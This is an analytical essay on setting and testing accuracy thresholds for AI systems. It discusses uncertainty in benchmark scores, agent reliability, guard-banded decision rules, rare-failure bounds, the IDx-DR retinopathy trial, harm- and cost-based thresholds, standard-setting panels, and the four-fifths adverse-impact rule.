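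### The questions asked and the questions that could have been asked

A score of 90% can refer to a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark or to its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

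The first of the two imaginary chatbots has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90%, with no uncertainty, because it would get the same 900 questions right if tested again. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, because another thousand questions might include more or fewer of the kind it can't do. Variation within questions adds uncertainty to both measures, while variation between questions affects only generalized accuracy.

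To separate the sources, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare among AI evaluators. In a simple version, every language model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, and the gap between them sets the chance of a correct answer, p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst treats the question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions and estimates from the data how much difficulty varies in that population. This shows how far a score would move if the test maker had drawn other questions. The method requires assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, but it also provides some ways to check them.

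Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation, which takes the average score and divides the spread of the results by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but running more trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The estimates barely changed. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer may be unable to tell which is better at science in general.

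In the same analysis, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. On the table task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder for them than others. The logic task showed the opposite pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

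A standard that requires "at least 90%" accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies benchmark or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy can reasonably be used for a fixed test given to every product. A certificate meant to reassure people about their own questions needs generalized accuracy, and even that covers only questions similar to those in the test.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

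Variation between runs complicates testing, and it is also a defect in the product for somebody who relies on an AI agent to issue refunds. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each refund completes five in a row only 59% of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this defect directly. They use "reliability" for a property of the agent, whereas in testing the word usually describes the test. They define twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. For example, they calculate outcome consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and averaging (2p − 1)² across the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

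The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Princeton University's comment to NIST drew on an earlier version with 14 models. Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected a mistake in how that version stated the consistency calculation. They tested the agents on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were.

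| Group | What the metrics capture | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Low for outcomes in all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | Whether performance survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most coped well with failures and formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
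| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match has improved; the separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks its rules, and how badly | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Answers still varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Hardware rounding and the load on the provider's servers can be enough to change an answer.

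Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before letting an agent work unsupervised. However, their evidence comes from two benchmarks, and they used a language model to judge the safety violations. For each benchmark, they also used only one scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and turns its output into actions.

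The choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find out how far their rankings would hold up under other conditions. Their measure runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1. When they treated a model and its scaffold as one product, the rankings scored between 0.94 and 0.99. When they asked which underlying model was best, the scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The formula shows why more questions don't help much:

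reliability = M / (M + T / tasks + S / scaffolds + R / (tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. Using an unlimited number of tasks removes T and R but not S. If S is as large as M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. In the real data, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. A certificate should therefore name the complete product the laboratory tested, since the same model may perform differently in other software.

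### Decision rules and guard bands

When a threshold falls inside the interval around a result, someone must decide what to do. Engineers who inspect grocery scales and waste water have had the same problem for decades. Their main reference is JCGM 106, a guide by a joint committee of international measurement organisations. One of those organisations, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), republished it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

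An inspector can make two mistakes under any decision rule for handling measurement uncertainty. A false pass is accepting an item whose true value violates the requirement, and a false fail is rejecting one whose true value meets it. The guide calls the probabilities of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the party each mistake usually harms.

Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, the inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. An item that measures almost exactly at the limit then has up to a 50% chance of getting the wrong verdict. The alternative, guarded acceptance, adds a safety margin called a guard band, and the measured value has to beat the required limit by the width of the band. A common width is two standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, this keeps the chance that an accepted item breaks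 a one-sided limit to at most 2.3%.

The band can also lie on the other side of the limit, so that the inspector rejects an item only when it has clearly failed. OIML's guide illustrates this with speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should write a ticket only when the measured speed is at least about 107 km/h.

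ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, doesn't impose a particular decision rule. If a customer wants a verdict, the laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer, unless the product standard already contains one. The laboratory must also document the rule, taking into account the risk of false passes and false fails, and identify it in its report. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, quotes these requirements in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). It expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one.

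### A pass mark for 1,000 questions

Suppose a standard requires a chatbot to answer at least 90% of questions acceptably. The laboratory draws 1,000 questions at random, asks each once, and passes the chatbot if at least 900 answers are acceptable. This is simple acceptance, and a Chinese standard for generative AI uses a similar plan. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a series of independent trials, shows how often chatbots with different true rates of acceptable answers would pass. Guarded acceptance needs a higher pass mark. To hold the chance of passing to 5% for a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 90%, the laboratory must require 916 acceptable answers.

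| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes if the mark is 900 | Passes if the mark is 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99.9% | 96% |

With a mark of 900, a chatbot fractionally below the required rate passes about half the time. Raising the mark to 916 nearly eliminates that problem but creates another, since a chatbot with a true rate of 92%, comfortably above the requirement, now fails three times in ten. No pass mark avoids both errors. Only a larger test can reduce them together:

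| Questions | Pass mark that holds false passes to 5% | Chance that a 92% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 916 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 9,050 | over 99.9% |

ILAC also describes rules with more than two verdicts. On the 1,000-question test, 916 or more could be a pass, 900 to 915 a conditional pass, 884 to 899 a conditional fail, and anything lower a fail. After a conditional verdict, the laboratory might ask a few thousand more questions, so that it spends money on large samples only when the first result is close.

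These figures hold only if the questions are independent. If the questions came in related groups, as in MGSM, and the standard error grew by the same factor, a chatbot with 88% accuracy would reach 900 about 15% of the time instead of 3%. The figures also apply only to a single attempt. A chatbot with a 5% chance of a false pass on each attempt has a 23% chance of at least one false pass over five attempts, which is a concern for any system that must be retested after every update.

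Dividing a test into parts that must each be passed makes the whole test harder to pass. ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) would require developers to evaluate robustness in each part of a system's domain of use against its own threshold. The aim is sensible, because a good average can hide a failure in fog or at night. But suppose the laboratory splits its 1,000 questions into ten topics and requires 90 correct answers out of 100 in each. A chatbot with a true rate of 92% in every topic would pass the undivided test 99% of the time, but would pass all ten topics only about 15% of the time. Anyone who writes such a standard has to require more questions, lower the thresholds for individual parts, or accept that many good systems will fail.

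### Failures too rare to see

Some requirements concern events that a test may never produce, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a poison or a car killing a pedestrian. Finding no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

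(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous answers is about 3 in 1,000. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death, the value of n at which 3/n equals 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the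 test would take about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, since the bound for one failure is roughly 4.7/n.

More frequent events are easier to measure. Reported injuries occurred about 77 times per 100 million miles, which reduces the required test distance to 3.9 million miles. A tester can therefore learn about injuries quickly, but has to assume some relationship between injuries and deaths to draw conclusions about deaths.

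For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also model how a system can fail and estimate the probability of each type of failure. This is much harder for a language model, because nobody can list its components and their failure rates as one would for a pump.

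### The diabetic retinopathy trial

A medical trial shows these choices in practice. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and early treatment can prevent much of the harm. In 2017 the company IDx tested IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for the disease without a doctor's involvement. The result led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR in 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

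Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images, which three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin used to decide who had more than mild disease. The final analysis included 819 of the 900 people.

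IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). In their abstract, Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded the endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

However, the lower end of the sensitivity interval is below 85%, so the trial didn't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above that figure. The trial could succeed without showing this. According to the methods section, it had to rule out two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each. The 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity were the alternative hypotheses, which the researchers used to calculate how many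 patients they needed.

A binomial calculation gives an idea of what would have counted as a fail. It puts the pass mark for sensitivity at about 161 of the 198 patients with the disease, although the trial's own regression model could move it slightly. Other decision rules would have required different numbers:

| Decision rule for sensitivity | Patients the software had to find, out of 198 | Verdict on 173 |
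|---|---|---|
| Interval must lie above 75%, as in the trial | about 161 | Pass |
| Measured value must be at least 85% | 169 | Pass |
| Interval must lie above 85% | about 179 | Fail |

Under the trial's rule, software that truly found 85% of cases had about a 94% chance of passing, and software that found only 80% still had more than a one-in-three chance. Specificity is easier to judge because its whole interval lies above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

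Missing data could also have changed a verdict. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, with the software wrong about all 40, sensitivity would fall to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). That would still pass the trial's own test but fail a simple requirement of 85%. The software couldn't get a usable picture for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. The trial accounted for such cases separately, by reporting the share of patients the software could image. If the test method had counted those ten as missed, sensitivity would have been 173 out of 208, or 83.2%.

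IDx paid for the trial, and the lead author was a director, employee and shareholder of the company. To guard against bias, the researchers discussed the endpoints with the FDA in advance, and an outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from it and the results until the data were final. But safeguards like these don't account for the difference between a laboratory and a clinic, and neither does a confidence interval. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, well above the top of the trial's confidence interval.

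### Who pays for uncertainty

The decision rule determines who bears the risk of a wrong verdict when a test is imprecise. Simple acceptance divides the risk between the maker and the public, which is why measurement specialists also call it "shared risk". Guarded acceptance puts most of it on the maker, who may have to improve a product that was already good enough. Placing the guard band on the other side of the limit puts the risk on the public, since a bad product stays on sale until someone proves it is bad. OIML's guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that should be based on the consequences of a wrong verdict.

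A false pass for a melanoma or retinopathy tool can mean untreated cancer or blindness, which is a good argument for guarded acceptance on sensitivity. But false fails also harm patients. If a regulator rejects a useful tool, some patients at a clinic with no eye specialist may get no examination at all. The argument for a wide guard band is weaker when patients have no alternative to the product.

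The rule also affects how much testing a maker will pay for. Under guarded acceptance, a larger test helps a good product pass, as the chatbot with a true rate of 92% showed. If a product fails only when it is clearly below the requirement, a small test helps a bad product pass. The chatbot with a true rate of 88%, two points too low, would pass a 1,000-question test about 37% of the time and a 100-question test about 86% of the time if the laboratory could reject it only with 95% confidence. A standard can stop makers from exploiting this by fixing the number of questions. Regulators of measuring instruments similarly cap a laboratory's measurement uncertainty.

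ILAC reasons that whoever receives a verdict bears the risk that it is wrong and also specifies the decision rule. That works for a factory that sends its gauges to a laboratory for calibration. But when an AI company commissions a test of its own chatbot, the company is the customer and can negotiate the rule, while the people who will rely on the chatbot have no part in the contract. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a product standard to contain the decision rule, in which case the company could not choose it.

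## Deriving a threshold from harm, cost or expert judgement

Even with a decision rule, somebody has to choose the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and in early 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that explained what "appropriate" means. A committee can work back from the harm it will tolerate, weigh the costs of different errors, ask a panel of experts, adopt a figure already in use elsewhere, or compare the system with people who do the same job.

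### Working back from tolerable harm

Suppose people sometimes ask a general-purpose chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and a wrong answer can put somebody in hospital. The committee first decides how often it will accept this, say once in a million conversations. It then estimates exposure, the share of conversations that include such a question, at 1 in 1,000. Most people who get a wrong answer come to no harm, because they read the packet or the error is small, so the committee puts the chance that a failure causes harm at 1 in 100. The three numbers fix the highest failure rate it can allow:

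harm rate = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

highest failure rate = (1 / 1,000,000) / (1/1,000 × 1/100) = 10%

The chatbot would pass if it answered 90% of dosage questions correctly. This threshold looks low for medical advice because the calculation assumes that only one conversation in 1,000 is about dosage and that only one wrong answer in 100 causes harm.

The result holds for one use only. If a pharmacy chain puts the same chatbot on its website, and 1 conversation in 100 there is about a dose, exposure is ten times higher and the allowed failure rate drops to 1%. At 1 conversation in 10, it drops to 0.1%. The test must also be larger, because by the rule of three a laboratory needs about 300 questions without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use the chatbot can't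 do this calculation for them.

The company can estimate exposure from a sample of conversations. The chance that a failure causes harm is much harder to estimate, because the company rarely learns what a user did next. If the committee assumes that 1 in 100 failures causes harm but the true figure is 1 in 10, a chatbot that just passes will injure ten times as many people as the committee intended. For catastrophic misuse of the most powerful models, there are hardly any incidents on which to base an estimate.

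Multiplying averages can also hide a link between the factors. For example, half of the people who ask about doses might be careful and half confused. A wrong answer harms 0.1% of the careful people and 1.9% of the confused ones, which averages 1%. The chatbot fails on 2% of the careful people's clear questions and 18% of the confused people's vague ones, which averages 10%. Both averages match the committee's figures, yet the rate of harm is 1.72 in a million, because most failures affect the people least able to catch them.

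The accepted rate is a choice, and stating it per conversation can make it look stricter than it is. At one hospital admission per million conversations, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year with this chatbot faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. At ten million conversations a day, ten people a day would end up in hospital.

### Weighing one error against another

The dosage calculation involves only one kind of error, but melanoma software makes two, so setting a threshold for it requires a rough estimate of how bad each one is.

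Take a patient whose chance of having melanoma is p. If the clinic refers her to a specialist and she is healthy, the referral was needless and costs C_FP (the cost of a false positive). If the clinic sends her home and she has melanoma, the miss costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative). The expected costs are:

referring her: (1 − p) × C_FP

sending her home: p × C_FN

Referral is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

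p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 needless referrals, the software should refer patients whose probability of melanoma is above 1/51, or about 2%. It can apply this operating threshold directly to its scores, provided that they are accurate probabilities.

The same costs also give an acceptance threshold. In the earlier example, 10,000 people go through screening and 100 have melanoma. Referring nobody misses all 100, at a cost of 5,000 needless referrals. A tool with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of them, which saves 4,500. It is therefore worth using as long as it raises fewer than 4,500 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people:

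minimum specificity = 1 − 4,500 / 9,900 = 54.5%

The example tool has a specificity of 95%. Its 10 misses and 495 false alarms give a weighted total of 995, so it easily meets the threshold. At the break-even point, 90 of the 4,590 people flagged would have melanoma, or 1 in 51, which is the same as the referral cut-off.

The bar is low because referring nobody is a poor policy. Referring everybody is another policy that needs no software, and it costs 9,900. A sensible committee would ask the tool to beat whichever of the two is cheaper, and the answer then depends heavily on the cost of a miss:

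| Cost of a miss, in needless referrals | Cheaper policy without the tool | Minimum specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refer nobody | 90.9% |
| 50 | Refer nobody | 54.5% |
| 100 | Refer everybody | 10.1% |
| 500 | Refer everybody | 50.5% |

The requirement falls and then rises as the harm from a miss increases. When a miss does little harm, false alarms are the main concern. When a miss does very great harm, the tool must spare a great many healthy people a referral to make up for the ten cancers it misses. If a miss is more than 990 times as harmful as a false alarm, no tool with 90% sensitivity can beat referring everybody.

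The threshold depends just as much on the share of people who are ill. In the NHS data on DERM, 2.5% of lesions were melanomas. If a miss counts 50 times as much as an unnecessary referral, referring everybody becomes a better policy than referring nobody, and the minimum specificity at 90% sensitivity drops to about 13%.

All this assumes that someone can say how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same method, in which a factor U multiplies the penalty for one type of error. They object that even assuming a valid U exists is a value judgement, because it implies that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which some philosophers deny.

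However, a threshold implies a ratio even if nobody states one. A clinic that refers patients only when the chance of melanoma exceeds 5% is acting as though missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as making a needless referral. The objection does establish that statistics can't supply the ratio, and a patient and a hospital manager may reasonably choose different ones. The harm from each needless referral may also grow with their number, since several thousand would fill the clinics and delay treatment for people who do have cancer.

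### Asking a panel

Exam boards have the same difficulty with pass marks, and they often turn to expert judgement. Their best-known procedure is named after William Angoff, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each panellist then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score she expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark. Many boards then let the panellists discuss their estimates, show them how real candidates did, and ask them to estimate again.

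A panel of three pharmacists might use the method to set a pass mark for the chatbot's answers about medicines:

| Question | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B | Pharmacist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual adult dose of a painkiller | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Dose for a small child | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| What to do after missing a pill | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | 75% | 60% | 45% |
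| Expected score out of 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The pass mark is 3.0 out of 4, or 75%. The three pharmacists agree on which questions are hard but differ by 20 percentage points on the overall standard, so three other pharmacists might have produced a noticeably different mark. The standard error of the average is nearly 6 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 25 pharmacists.

Discussion usually brings panellists' judgements closer together, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, and a quiet panellist may have deferred to a senior one. The judgements are also hard to make. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a science test. The predictions weren't very accurate, and they were worse for borderline pupils than for the class as a whole.

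The method is also hard to apply to AI because nobody has much experience of borderline chatbots, whereas a teacher has met hundreds of borderline pupils. Panellists cannot rely on their sense of which questions are difficult either, since the question writers' own difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were a poor guide for language models.

The contrasting-groups method avoids imaginary candidates. Experts sort real candidates whose work they know into those who are competent and those who aren't, without seeing their test scores. All the candidates then take the test, and the board looks for the mark that best separates the two groups. Suppose that pharmacists have tried 60 chatbot products at length and consider 40 fit for the public and 20 unfit:

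| Possible pass mark | Unfit products that pass | Fit products that fail | Total errors | Total if each false pass counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| 85% | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 90% | 1 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

A pass mark of 85% produces the fewest errors. If the board considers passing an unfit product five times as bad as failing a fit one, it should choose 90%. The choice of mark therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, even though the experts never discussed this.

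This method depends on how the experts sort the products, and they may all miss the same flaw. If none of them noticed that a product gives worse advice in Spanish, the pass mark won't reflect it. The method also needs plenty of candidates near the borderline. A school has thousands of pupils, but there may be only ten AI products of a new type, several of them built on the same underlying model. Exam researchers have often found that two methods give different pass marks for the same exam, so a standard should record which method it used, who was on the panel and how much the panellists disagreed.

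### The four-fifths rule

Some thresholds remain in use because they are familiar and easy to apply, although no calculation or panel produced them. American employers have used one such threshold since the 1970s to check whether a hiring test disadvantages a group, and it is now used for hiring software as well.

The employer divides the number of people hired from each group by the number who applied, then divides each group's hiring rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact on that group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35% / 50%, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

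California's fair-employment agency used the four-fifths (0.80) threshold for adverse impact in its 1972 guidelines. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. No estimate of harm supports choosing 0.80 over 0.75 or 0.85. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing and simple to calculate, but finds many ambiguities in how it is defined and used.

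Under the Guidelines, an employer may keep a procedure even when a low ratio indicates adverse impact, if a validation study shows that the procedure relates to the job. The threshold therefore triggers a closer look, which makes its arbitrariness easier to accept than that of a simple pass mark.

The rule's main technical weakness is that it is unreliable in small samples. Suppose an employer has a 50% chance of hiring any applicant, male or female. With 20 applicants of each sex, the binomial distribution gives a 46% chance that one sex's hiring rate will fall below four fifths of the other's by luck alone. With 200 of each, the chance is about 3%. Now suppose the true hiring rates are 50% for men and 35% for women. With 20 applicants of each sex, the rule would fail to flag the women's disadvantage 37% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* examined both errors across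 a range of passing rates and concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and wrongly flag many fair practices.

When the numbers are large, the four-fifths rule can instead miss a real disparity. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold, although the gap amounts to 800 jobs and is far too large to be chance. Under the regulation's exceptions, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Employers and agencies therefore need a significance test as well as the four-fifths ratio.

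#### Its legal position in 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employers should assess adverse impact when they use AI to select staff, but the agency has since removed it from its website. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued in June, declared the Guidelines unconstitutional but noted that they were still in effect.

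The opinion's central argument is that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to make race-based decisions, which the law forbids, to keep the results equal. One of its examples is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or throw them out because of race. Under the opinion, tests would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Whoever sues would also have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

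In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. She argues that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, which is a question of construct validity, and that software can reject qualified people for reasons the employer can't explain. The two sides disagree less about the 0.80 threshold than about whether a low ratio should lead to a demand for evidence that the test works or a presumption that it does.

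The government has begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, announced an interim rule deleting references to the Guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and the agency stated that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. However, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring because that liability will outlast the Guidelines.

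#### Publishing a ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary that includes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

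This means the city doesn't have to defend a threshold, and applicants, journalists and lawyers can draw their own conclusions. It also gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is influential enough for the law to cover it.

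### Several metrics and several groups

A committee that cares about both missed cancers and false alarms can combine them in one score or set a minimum for each. Combining makes the verdict simple but can bury the thing that matters. A popular combination is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The example melanoma tool, which finds 90 of 100 melanomas with 495 false alarms, has an F1 of 26%. A tool that finds only 20 of the 100, with 32 false alarms, also has an F1 of 26%. If one miss is as bad as 50 needless referrals, the first tool's errors are equivalent to 995 needless referrals and the second's to 4,032. A more general version, the F-score, has a setting called β that gives more weight to either misses or false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β's effect isn't linear, so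 even a developer who knows exactly how much more one error matters can't easily choose the right value, and an outsider can't easily infer the developer's priorities from it. They favour reporting the metrics separately.

Separate minimums are easier to read, but choosing how strict to be on each metric still involves weighing one kind of error against the other. Separate minimums can also reject the better tool. If a standard requires 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the example tool passes. A tool with 89% sensitivity and 99% specificity fails, although it would miss 11 cancers and raise 99 false alarms, for a total cost of only 649. A standard could accept such a tool by setting a slightly lower minimum on each metric and limiting the total cost.

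A skin cancer detection tool can perform well on average but poorly on dark skin, so a standard may require it to reach the threshold for every group. The standard may instead limit the gap between groups, as the four-fifths rule does by requiring the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Used alone, such a limit can favour the worse tool. A tool with 60% sensitivity on light skin and 50% on dark skin has a ratio of 0.83 and would pass, while one with 100% and 79% would fail despite finding more cancers in both groups. For a medical tool, a minimum level for each group protects patients better than a ratio.

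Checking a minimum for each subgroup takes a lot of data. Three skin tones, two sexes and four age bands make 24 groups, so a test set with 100 melanomas would have an average of about four per group. To measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about 138 melanomas per group, or some 3,300 in all. If 1% of people have the disease, the laboratory would have to screen about 330,000 people or collect known cases from hospital archives. Developers without that many cases often match their test data to the population on sex and on skin tone separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can give a misleading estimate for combined groups such as Black women.

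The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on, but sets no minimum for any of them. In a non-binding guide that draws on a Spanish pilot scheme, Spain's AI supervisory agency advises providers to keep their systems to minimum accuracy levels throughout the systems' working lives and to document the thresholds and metrics (AESIA, 2025). Providers choose these levels themselves, but should fix them in advance.

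### Who makes the value judgement

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that every stage of such an evaluation involves a value judgement. Choosing a metric decides which errors count, and balancing several metrics decides which of those errors matter more. The composition of the test data determines which people the tester will notice errors for, and setting the acceptance threshold decides how much harm is tolerable. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, nobody can judge a threshold of 95% without knowing which metrics were used, how they were balanced and what the test data contained.

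Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a family doctor to spot suspicious moles and refer them. Software that replaced the dermatologists would have to be very good, but a lower level of performance might be acceptable if it only supplemented the family doctor. They conclude from cases like this that uniform thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's many high-risk uses. They also doubt that the coming European standards will help much, since standards committees usually avoid hard ethical questions. They expect the committees to specify procedures and leave the choices to providers, with enforcement agencies as the final check.

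The argument is convincing against a single number for every use, but weaker against a number for a particular use, such as melanoma software that sends people home without seeing a doctor. Somebody will decide whether that product goes on sale, and the decision sets a threshold whether or not anyone writes it down. Writing it down lets outsiders see the threshold and dispute it. A patients' group can challenge a rule that one missed melanoma counts as much as 50 needless referrals far more easily than a requirement for "appropriate accuracy".

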